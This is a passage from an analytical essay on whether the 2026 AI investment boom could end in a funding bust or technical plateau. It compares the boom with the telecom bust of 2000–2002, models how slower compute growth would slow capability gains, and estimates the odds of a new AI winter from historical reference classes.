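The best argument against treating the AI winters as a precedent is that deep learning has paying customers. The research that DARPA and the Science Research Council funded before the winters earned almost nothing, so it stopped when the grants ended. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. If investors stopped funding new models, developers could still charge people to use the existing ones.

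That revenue protects existing services better than it protects new construction. Nine cloud companies were on course to spend $957 billion in 2026, roughly 19 times OpenAI's annual revenue. This comparison exaggerates the gap between AI spending and AI revenue, since other AI developers have revenue too and some of the new data centres will do ordinary computing. But the companies are building for customers they expect to have later. The ECB describes the earnings that investors expect from AI firms as "very ambitious", so investors could be disappointed even if revenue grows quickly.

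AI also has more than a billion users, whereas manufacturers had built only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. People are very unlikely to abandon a technology used this widely. But many users pay nothing, and serving them costs developers money, so the number of users is better evidence that AI is useful than that it is profitable.

The technical difference is even larger. The earlier methods mostly worked on small problems and were hard to extend, whereas deep-learning models have mostly improved as developers made them larger. METR's tests in November 2026 showed rapid progress. Schwartz complained that he saw no new ideas, which would be hard to say of models that help prove famous mathematical conjectures.

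These points are strong evidence that deep learning differs from the AI of the 1980s. They are weaker evidence that its funding is safe, because the telecommunications industry also had large revenue, a fast-growing number of users and measured growth in 2000, when its bust began.

### Concentrated funding and borrowed money

The first reason to take the winters seriously is how AI is funded. According to Huxiu, capital expenditure by the four biggest spenders had reached 2.44 per cent of American economic output, and AI took 82.7 per cent of all American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3 per cent in 2021. Rounds of $1 billion or more made up 17.8 per cent of AI fundraising deals, up from 4.4 per cent in 2021.

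A few competing companies are still a safer source of funding than one government agency. If the head of one company loses faith in AI, the others may see a chance to get ahead. But the companies sell shares and bonds to many of the same investors, so a loss of confidence could affect them all at once. They also own parts of the companies they supply. Lichtenberg reports that some of Alphabet's and Amazon's income comes from their stakes in Anthropic rising in value. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore reduce its backers' reported profits.

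Debt is the larger difference from the earlier cases. When DARPA ended a programme, its contractors did not have to repay the money they had already spent. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre has to keep making loan payments even if customers don't come, and it has to repay or refinance the loan by a fixed date. If it defaults, its lenders can take it to court.

Meta, for example, built its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent. This kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The project's bonds had a strong A+ credit rating but yielded 6.58 per cent, according to Lichtenberg. The ECB expects that if AI earnings disappoint, companies will gradually have to recognise such debts in their own accounts, which would worsen their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this to December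 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its balance sheet.

AI borrowing was also likely to grow. Lagarde described AI bond sales in November 2026 as still at an early stage, and expected a wider range of companies to join the hyperscalers in issuing bonds. None of the AI winters involved debt on a similar scale, so a forecaster has to look outside AI for a comparison.

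### The telecommunications bust of 2000 to 2002

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute the boom to simultaneous changes in regulation and technology. A 1996 law had opened local telephone services to more competition, while fibre-optic cables, digital mobile networks and dial-up internet access were all improving quickly. These changes made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and the forecasts investors relied on turned out to be badly wrong.

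Capital expenditure more than doubled in four years and then fell almost all the way back. The spending figures below are from Brogan (2017), in *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016*, and cover American telephone, mobile and cable companies. The traffic figures are estimates for the main long-distance internet lines in the United States each December, from Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*:

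| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Internet traffic, terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.3 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 65.3 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 72.1 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | – |
| 2003 | 57.0 | – |

Spending fell by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2003, which easily qualifies as an investment bust. At its lowest, spending was slightly above its 1996 level, or slightly below it after inflation, so the bust erased roughly all of the boom's growth. The damage went well beyond the network companies. Noam (2006) writes that the industry worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, its shares lost $4 trillion in value, equipment manufacturing collapsed, and research and development "withered".

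Bankruptcies peaked later than spending. Light Reading's *Chapter 11* (2003) counts 7 filings by telecommunications carriers in 2000, 26 in 2001, 33 in 2002 and 8 in 2003 before it was published, though its stated total of about 87 does not match these figures. Converge Digest's *WSJ* (2003), citing the ratings agency Standard & Poor's, reports that 74 companies had defaulted on $112.6 billion of debt since 1999. Another $63 billion of telecommunications and cable debt was due by the end of 2005, and the most indebted borrowers were unlikely to be able to refinance it.

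WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Its customers kept their service, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told Congress that he saw no crisis in service, according to Government Technology. Most of the carriers that Light Reading counted were still operating in 2003. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, so shareholders and lenders took much of the loss and the networks stayed open.

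### Why growing traffic did not save the builders

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year during the boom and, according to Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth*, was still growing at close to that rate in 2003. Many companies had expected far more. People in the industry often said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 25,000 in four years, whereas doubling once a year multiplies it by 16.

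The faster rate had once been roughly accurate. Odlyzko's estimates rise from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, more than ninefold growth a year. Growth then slowed to a doubling each year, but much of the industry kept planning for the faster rate. The same mistake is possible with any fast trend in AI, because even accurately measured growth may not last.

Even a company that forecast traffic correctly could fail. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, based its original plan on traffic doubling each year. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed. Rivals who believed the higher growth figures got them without a struggle and built cables on the same scale. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land added to its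 difficulties, and it went bankrupt in 2002.

The House Financial Services Committee heard that year that overbuilding and slower traffic growth had made the price of network capacity plummet in 2000 and 2001, leaving companies like Global Crossing unable to support their debts. Odlyzko's figures show no slowdown in traffic growth in those two years, so overbuilding is the better explanation. An AI company could predict demand correctly and still fail in the same way if its competitors built too many data centres.

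How much the industry overbuilt depends on what one counts. Only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was in use in mid-2001, according to the Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Yet *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, an economic study of long-distance routes, finds no evidence of excess in the network miles that companies owned. It finds excess only after adding capacity they leased from or swapped with one another.

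Both findings can be true, because a route counts the same whether its cable contains ten strands of fibre or several hundred. The swaps also resemble the circular financing of AI. If two companies each use half of the other's cable, both can advertise a larger network without building any more cable.

### How long the recovery took

Estimates of the recovery time vary as much as they do for the second AI winter. Noam says the industry stabilised in 2004, four years after spending peaked. Brogan's figures show that annual spending did not pass its 1998 level until 2013. USTelecom, the trade association where Brogan worked, reports in its *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) that spending did not pass its 1999 level until 2022. Its *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024, still 24 per cent below the 2000 figure before adjusting for inflation.

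The longer estimates make the recovery look worse than it was. Equipment improved so much that a dollar bought far more capacity in 2013 than in 1998, and Brogan does not adjust for this. Spending in 2000 also rested on false beliefs about demand, so it is a poor benchmark for recovery. For most purposes 2004 is the better date, although a supplier that needed sales to return to their 2000 level would not have got them.

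O'Trakoun (2025) writes in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up with supply, so the investment did not go to waste. With 5 per cent of the fibre in use and traffic doubling every year, demand would have filled the rest in a little over four years. But Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry is that companies never used much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had often buried four pipes and put fibre in only one, and they later ran newer fibre through the empty ones. This is informed opinion, and Odlyzko asked for firmer data, but it suggests that the ditches and pipes kept their value better than the fibre.

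### Where the comparison with telecommunications fails

O'Trakoun compared investment in telecommunications equipment from early 1995 with American investment in computers and software from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. He found similar growth in the first two and a half years, 37 per cent for telecommunications equipment and 23 per cent for computers and software. The second figure covers all business computing, so it understates the growth of AI. Data centre construction, however, nearly tripled in the period, while construction of telecommunications facilities grew by only 8 per cent and did not surge until 1999.

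Those figures stop in mid-2025, and spending has since risen steeply. Huxiu puts American investment in information equipment and software at 5.37 per cent of economic output, more than at the height of the internet boom in 2000. AI spending has grown so fast that even a severe fall would only return it to a recent level. If the nine largest cloud companies cut their spending by 52 per cent from its 2026 level, they would still spend about $460 billion a year, close to what they spent in 2025. The same percentage fall returned American telecommunications companies' spending to its level about seven years earlier.

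The borrowers are different too. Global Crossing had no large, profitable business to support it while it waited for customers. In that respect it was much more like CoreWeave than a hyperscaler, so the comparison fits the weaker borrowers better than the companies that do most of the spending.

The most important difference is that AI chips lose value much faster than buried fibre. Cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, while a cable can work for decades. If a company borrows $10 billion for ten years and repays $1 billion a year, it still owes $5 billion after five years. Cable that lasts 20 years would then have three-quarters of its life left, while chips that last five years would have no remaining use or resale value.

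An unused chip is also a worse asset than an unused cable. Dark fibre costs little to leave in the ground, and its owner can connect it when customers arrive. Chips become obsolete in storage. They also use so much electricity that an old one may not be worth running, even if it was free, once newer ones can do the same work with less power. If demand for AI took four years to catch up with supply, as it might have done for fibre, most of the surplus chips would be near the end of their useful lives. The buildings and power connections would remain usable, much as the empty conduits did.

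Short-lived chips could make a bust shorter. Surplus fibre competed with new cable for years because it hardly wears out. Surplus chips would leave the market sooner, and companies would have to buy replacements just to keep existing services running. If chips lasted five years and companies had bought the same number every year, companies would retire a fifth of them each year, and three years without orders would cut capacity by 60 per cent. But spending doubled in 2026, so a large share of the chips are new and a surplus would shrink slowly at first. Lenders would probably lose more than they did on fibre, but chipmakers might see orders return sooner than fibre makers did.

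## How much progress would slow if spending fell or scaling stopped working

Internet traffic kept doubling after American telecommunications companies cut their spending by half. AI progress depends more directly on spending, because AI companies use much of their computing power to develop the next model. Under fairly simple assumptions, an investment bust would slow AI progress to roughly its pace from 2019 to 2025. Some researchers expect a much sharper slowdown.

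### From money to capability

AI companies turn money into better models in several steps:

1. They buy or rent chips, along with the buildings and electricity needed to run them.
2. They divide the computing power between training new models, running experiments and serving customers.
3. Researchers use the experiments to test ideas, such as a new model design or a better way to filter training data.
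4. The ideas that work raise algorithmic efficiency, so a model of a given capability takes less computing power to train.

A fall in spending can therefore slow progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. Experiments use far more computing power than final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing.

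*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. If physical computing power grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows 24-fold.

### Chips that are already installed

A bust reduces purchases of new chips, but existing chips keep working. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI.

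Suppose a company's purchases of computing power have grown at that rate and it bought 100 units last year. Including its smaller purchases from earlier years, it owns about 167 units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so if the company halves its spending this year, it still buys 65 units. It then owns 232 units, 39 per cent more than before. Few of its chips are old enough to retire, so its total would shrink only if it almost stopped buying.

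The leading developers could also use a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If other companies gave up chips in a bust, these three might rent them cheaply. But a developer short of cash might instead move its own chips from research to serving paying customers.

### A worked example

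Growth in physical compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add. Fourfold growth in physical compute contributes ln 4, or 1.39, and sixfold growth in efficiency contributes ln 6, or 1.79, for a total of ln 24, or 3.18. If only physical compute stops growing, effective compute grows at 1.79 ÷ 3.18, or 56 per cent, of its former logarithmic rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's doubling time for the time horizon at 3.6 months. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would lengthen to 3.6 ÷ 0.56, or about 6.4 months. If fewer experiments also cut the yearly efficiency gain to threefold, it would lengthen to about 10.4 months.

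| Scenario | Physical compute, yearly growth | Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | Time horizon doubles every | Time to go from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold | 6-fold | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| Spending halves, as in the example above | 1.4-fold | 6-fold | 5.4 months | 14 months |
| Physical compute stops growing | None | 6-fold | 6.4 months | 17 months |
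| Physical compute stops growing, with fewer experiments | None | 3-fold | 10.4 months | 27 months |

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. A doubling time of 6.4 months would be slightly faster, and one of 10.4 months somewhat slower. Neither would look much like the decades when machine translation or neural networks barely advanced.

### How fast algorithms improve

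Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived the sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, to see how much computing power alone raises capability. They credited the rest of the progress to algorithms. They had only three families of models to compare, and the resulting estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

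Other methods mostly give lower figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest training runs in the study used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than the leading models need.

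This table applies each estimate to the case in which physical compute stops growing after rising fourfold a year:

| Source of estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time horizon would double every |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 11.5 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 8.9 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 6.4 months |
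| Ho and colleagues, highest estimate | 50-fold | 4.9 months |

The growth rate of physical compute matters less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about fivefold a year for the largest models. Using that rate would change the figure from 6.4 months to 6.8.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only most of them.

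Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 809 models and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computing power, so they expect progress to slow significantly if computing power grows more slowly. If only 10 to 20 per cent of the growth in time horizons came from other sources, time horizons would double every 18 to 36 months without more computing power.

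This is probably too pessimistic for 2026. The best early model in their comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. They report that computing power at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years, but growth of fivefold a year would have produced only a 25-fold increase. Their data also end in March 2025, soon after developers began using a new kind of training that made models much better at reasoning.

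### Gains that depend on scale

Some better algorithms help only large models, so chips and algorithms are not as separate as the worked example treats them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Some of the efficiency gain that researchers credit to transformers therefore came from running them on more chips, and would stop growing if computing power did.

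Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for a change in scale to inflate the result. Davidson is guessing about the companies' private methods and asks them to publish the data.

The 6.4-month estimate may also be too slow, because it combines a sixfold estimate from a period when time horizons doubled every seven months with a 3.6-month doubling time from 2026. If effective compute still has the same effect on time horizons, it must now be growing about 480-fold a year for them to double every 3.6 months. Chips provide only fourfold growth, so algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of 120. Losing the growth in chips would then lengthen the doubling time only to about 4.6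 months. But a 120-fold gain from algorithms is hard to believe. More likely, newer training methods especially improve performance on long tasks, and nobody knows how much those methods depend on more computing power.

### Whether efficiency gains would last

Whitfill and colleagues dispute the assumption that efficiency could keep growing steadily without more compute. In their model, experiments limit algorithmic progress and new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more experiments. They conclude that halving the growth rate of research computing would halve the growth rate of time horizons. When the model includes human researchers, the growth rate of time horizons falls by about 45 per cent instead of half.

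The simplest version of this model assumes that a fixed amount of experimenting adds a fixed amount to efficiency. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at the sixfold rate, it gains 1.79 a year:

| Year after compute stops growing | Efficiency at end of year | Gain during the year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8-fold | 11 months |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6-fold | 23 months |
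| 3 | 6.4 | 1.4-fold | 35 months |

The threefold gain in the worked example is therefore reasonable for the first year but too optimistic for a long bust. A short pause in spending would slow progress only a little, but several years of flat spending could nearly stop it.

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast when models would reach a time horizon of one month, using OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slowed from about 2028. They expected it in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. Both forecasts are already out of date because time horizons have grown much faster than the trend the forecasts started from. The relationship between compute and progress could still hold. They tested part of it on two families of models and found a good fit, with some signs that returns fall for the largest models. If returns do fall, the delays would be longer.

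### AI that does AI research

AI agents now do part of the research themselves, which could make up for some of the lost spending. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. If research compute halves and labour stays the same, progress slows by 27 per cent. If better agents double labour at the same time, progress is about 7 per cent faster than before. But the agents also run on chips, so a developer with less computing power has to choose between running agents and running the experiments they design.

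METR estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 per cent of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the report as evidence that progress at Anthropic was already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration would disappear in a bust.

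Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for AI to keep speeding up its own development with no increase in staff or training compute. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. The researchers roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, and that this figure is rising. Below 15 per cent, improvements still help with the next round of research, but each round helps less than the one before.

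AI research therefore seems to weaken the link between spending and progress but not remove it. Davidson is more optimistic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he sees a good chance that a shortage of computing power would not stop AI from accelerating its own progress. If he is right, a bust that came after AI had crossed the threshold might hardly slow progress.

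### Limits of data, power, chips and money

Scaling could also stop working while investors are still willing to pay for it. If developers cannot get more chips or electricity, they can still look for better algorithms, and the 6.4-month case is a fair guide. The slowdown would be far worse if models stopped improving no matter how much effective compute went into them. Better algorithms would then make existing abilities cheaper without adding new ones, and time horizons would stop growing.

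The nearest limit is probably the length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than nine months are not worthwhile because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. The largest runs should reach nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the doubling time in the worked example would rise only from 3.6 to 4.0 months.

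Estimates of when training text will run out depend on how much of it a model needs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. An older rule recommended 20 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may need 240 per parameter in use. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations needs 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

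Developers can repeat the same text up to about five times with little loss, which reduces the need to 80 trillion different tokens. Data requirements also grow more slowly than compute. At 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, the same ratio requires 63 trillion tokens, or about 13 trillion different tokens repeated five times. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* suggests that images, video and audio could roughly triple the available data.

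For power and chips, the main problem is construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. This would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The forecast has looked too cautious so far. It started from growth of about 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's computing, but by November 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

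| Limit | Estimate | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | Nine months | Around 2027 |
| Text | 80 trillion different tokens for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations | Already, for the very largest sparse models; later for others |
| Power and data centres | Two to three years to build the largest | Already, for anyone who needs them sooner |
| Chips | Enough by 2030 for a run 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's | Probably after 2030 |
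| Cost | $1 trillion for one developer's computing cluster | 2030 to 2035 |

The chip estimate dates from 2024 and its range is very wide. These limits would make each further increase in scale slower or more expensive rather than stop scaling on a single date, so investors would have more time to change their minds.

### The claim that pre-training had hit a wall

In late 2024, many people thought progress had plateaued in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The next month, he told a conference that data was not growing because there is only one internet.

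This was partly true. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and it scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The company's much smaller o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, had already scored 2.16. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, a second stage that rewards successful answers.

AI progress as a whole did not slow down. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method often detects accelerations that are not there. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a set of programming tests that gave models only five attempts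 and no outside tools.

Progress in pre-training then sped up too. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, on a test set from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell slowly from 2022 until early 2026 and about seven times faster after that. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Anthropic figures that also show a sharp fall in loss for an unreleased model from November 2026.

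The people who said AI had hit a wall mistook slow returns from one method for a limit on the whole field. Developers got past the slowdown by spending heavily on another method, which they might not have been able to afford during a bust. Loss figures alone also don't show how much improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, so the acceleration of 2026 may depend more on spending than the low computing figures for Claude suggest.

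## How likely a stall is and how long it might last

The history of AI suggests a 10% to 25% chance that the present boom will end in another winter within five years. This estimate rests on only one or two events, so good evidence about AI in 2026 can easily outweigh it. The length of a winter is even harder to estimate, because the second one lasted from six to about 25 years, depending on the measure.

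### Counting the winters

A winter can begin only during a boom, so the simplest estimate counts only boom years. If the booms ran from 1956 to 1973, 1980 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026, they lasted 38 years in total and two of them ended in winters. That is a rate of 5.3 per cent a year. The chance of at least one winter in five years of boom is 1 − (1 − 0.053)⁵, or about 24 per cent.

If the 1970s were not a winter, as Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM, the first boom ran from 1956 to 1987, and there has been one winter in 45 boom years. That lowers the rate to 2.2 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent over five years. Huxiu also counts only the late 1980s as a real winter. Giving equal weight to the one-winter and two-winter counts yields about 17 per cent over five years.

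The count also depends on when the second winter ended. Leaving out every year from 1987 to 2012 assumes that it lasted 25 years. If it ended in 1993, the usual date, there were another 19 years in which a new winter could have begun but didn't. Two winters in 57 years is a rate of 3.5 per cent a year, or a 16 per cent chance over five years. Assuming that winters are shorter therefore lowers the estimated chance of a new one, although AI attracted so little interest in the 1990s that there was hardly a boom to end.

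### How little two events can show

If winters begin at random at a steady yearly rate *r*, the chance of exactly *n* of them in *T* years is

(*rT*)ⁿ × e^(−*rT*) ÷ *n*!

Two winters in 38 years give an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.6 to 19 per cent for the yearly rate, or a 3 to 61 per cent chance of at least one winter in five years. Two or more winters in 38 years would have had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of happening at any lower rate, as would two or fewer at any higher rate.

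A record this short fits very different rates of AI winters almost equally well. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is either 3 or 10 per cent a year and considers both equally likely. The chance of a winter within five years is 14 per cent at the lower rate and 39 per cent at the higher. The chance of exactly two winters in 38 years, as in the historical record, is 21 per cent at the lower rate and 16 per cent at the higher. After learning the record, the forecaster should raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

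Current evidence can easily matter more than the history of AI winters. If hyperscalers began cancelling data centres, and such cancellations were three times as likely before a bust as at other times, a forecaster who had put the chance of a bust at 24 per cent should raise it to 49 per cent.

Haigh's count of one winter in 45 years is more informative about high rates. That count is seven times as likely if winters start at a rate of 3 per cent a year as at 10 per cent. Better records of American AI funding in the 1970s would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the arithmetic would.

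The calculation also treats every boom year alike, but 2026 was not typical. Huxiu's "temperature index" combines five signs of an overheated market, including how quickly valuations rise and how soon companies raise money again. The index has typically been near zero since 2016. It stood at −0.13 in 2021, the peak of the last funding boom, and reached 2.43 in 2026. This is a reason to expect a higher risk than the historical average, but nobody can say how much higher, because the index covers only 11 years and none of them was a winter.

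### Other reference classes

The boom's chance of continuing can also be estimated from its age alone, without using the past winters. If 2026 is a random moment in the boom's life, the chance that a 14-year-old boom lasts another five years is 14 ÷ (14 + 5), or 74 per cent, so the chance that it ends within five years is 26 per cent. The weak point is the assumption that the moment is random, since people are asking about the end of the boom now partly because AI shares have just fallen.

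The answer varies far more when the class includes cases other than whole AI booms:

| Reference class | Record | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms, counting both winters | 2 winters in 38 years | 24% |
| AI booms, counting only the second | 1 winter in 45 years | 11% |
| The present boom's age | 14 years so far | 26% |
| Funding for single AI themes | Fell by more than half in 14 of 84 yearly comparisons | 60% |
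| All private investment in AI | Never halved in 12 yearly comparisons | 0%, but up to about 70% is possible |
| Major technologies of the 19th and 20th centuries | 37 of 51 led to bubbles | 73%, with no time limit |

The 60 per cent figure assumes that a theme such as computer vision or medical AI runs the same risk every year. Total funding has been steadier than funding for individual themes, as the yearly private investment figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* confirm. A broader total, which adds takeovers, minority stakes and public share offerings, did fall by 44 per cent, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, but that took two years.

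More than half of that drop was in takeovers, which pay a company's previous owners and may not fund any research. *Global corporate investment in AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that the Stanford series also excludes listed companies, such as the big technology firms, and what companies spend internally on research and infrastructure. The series therefore misses most of the data centre boom, and neither a fall nor a steady total would show whether hyperscalers were still building.

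The record for single themes has become more relevant as money has moved into large models. In Huxiu's database, companies developing the leading models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, in 2025 dollars. The 60 per cent figure is still too high for these companies, because many themes in the sample were so small that a few deals could double or halve their funding.

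The figure for major technologies is about share prices, which can crash while spending continues. Most of the 37 bubbles were not disastrous, and many of the technologies eventually became profitable. The study is good evidence that an important technology can have a bubble, but it helps little in predicting when spending on that technology will fall.

### Whether anyone can see a bubble in advance

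According to research on the past century cited in a Times Ascent column (2025), the chance of a crash passed 50 per cent once an industry's shares had risen far enough. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School studied 5,306 booms and busts in shares over 43 years. They found that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst, according to Evidence Investor. Both findings may be right, because a large rise can make a crash more likely without making it clear which booms will crash or when.

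Economists at Cambridge and London Business School trained language models to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets from 170 years of The Economist. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the resulting index put the chance of an AI bubble at 97 per cent in September 2026, compared with 94 per cent before the dotcom crash. The 97 per cent is the top of a range, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026), and two other statistical methods gave different estimates.

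The economists also found that financial journalists "cry wolf", publishing many warnings that prove excessive. Their index is meant to detect when coverage is unusually intense compared with this usual level of warnings. Even if the index works, it estimates whether a bubble exists, not when it will end, and bubbles can last for years.

### Estimating the chance of a technical plateau

All these counts concern money. A scaling plateau needs its own definition, and few forecasters have written one. *Long list of AI questions*, a set of proposed forecasting questions, suggests a usable one for a programming test. Progress has stalled if the best score improves by less than 2 per cent in four years. The question applies only until models reach 30 per cent accuracy, which is sensible because scores on a nearly solved test can barely rise, and that would look like a stall.

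Deep learning as a whole has had no plateau lasting close to four years since 2012. But 14 years without one would be unsurprising even if the chance were 10 per cent each year, since it would happen 23 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁴). With 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only rates above about 21 per cent a year. Plateaus are not rare in the longer history, as symbolic AI ran into serious technical limits in the 1970s and again in the 1980s. Current measurements are much better evidence about the next year or two. Time horizons are doubling every few months, so the field is not in a plateau now, although it could enter one later.

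### Forecasts that have already failed

Several prominent researchers thought a new AI winter was starting around 2020, according to Salem Press' *Seasons of AI*. The chapter reprints a 2019 article by Sebastian Schuchmann, who compared the promises, funding and technical limits of the boom of the time with those of earlier booms. Attendance at AI conferences had reached or passed its 1980s peak, and Schuchmann warned that disillusionment could follow, with funding and job openings falling quickly.

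The predicted winter did not arrive, as Vanian (2021) noted in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*. By Stanford's figures, private investment was two and a half times as large in 2021 as in 2019. The episode is a reason for caution in treating high conference attendance as a sign of a coming winter. Attendance peaked before the second winter, but in 2019 it was passing that earlier peak and still rising.

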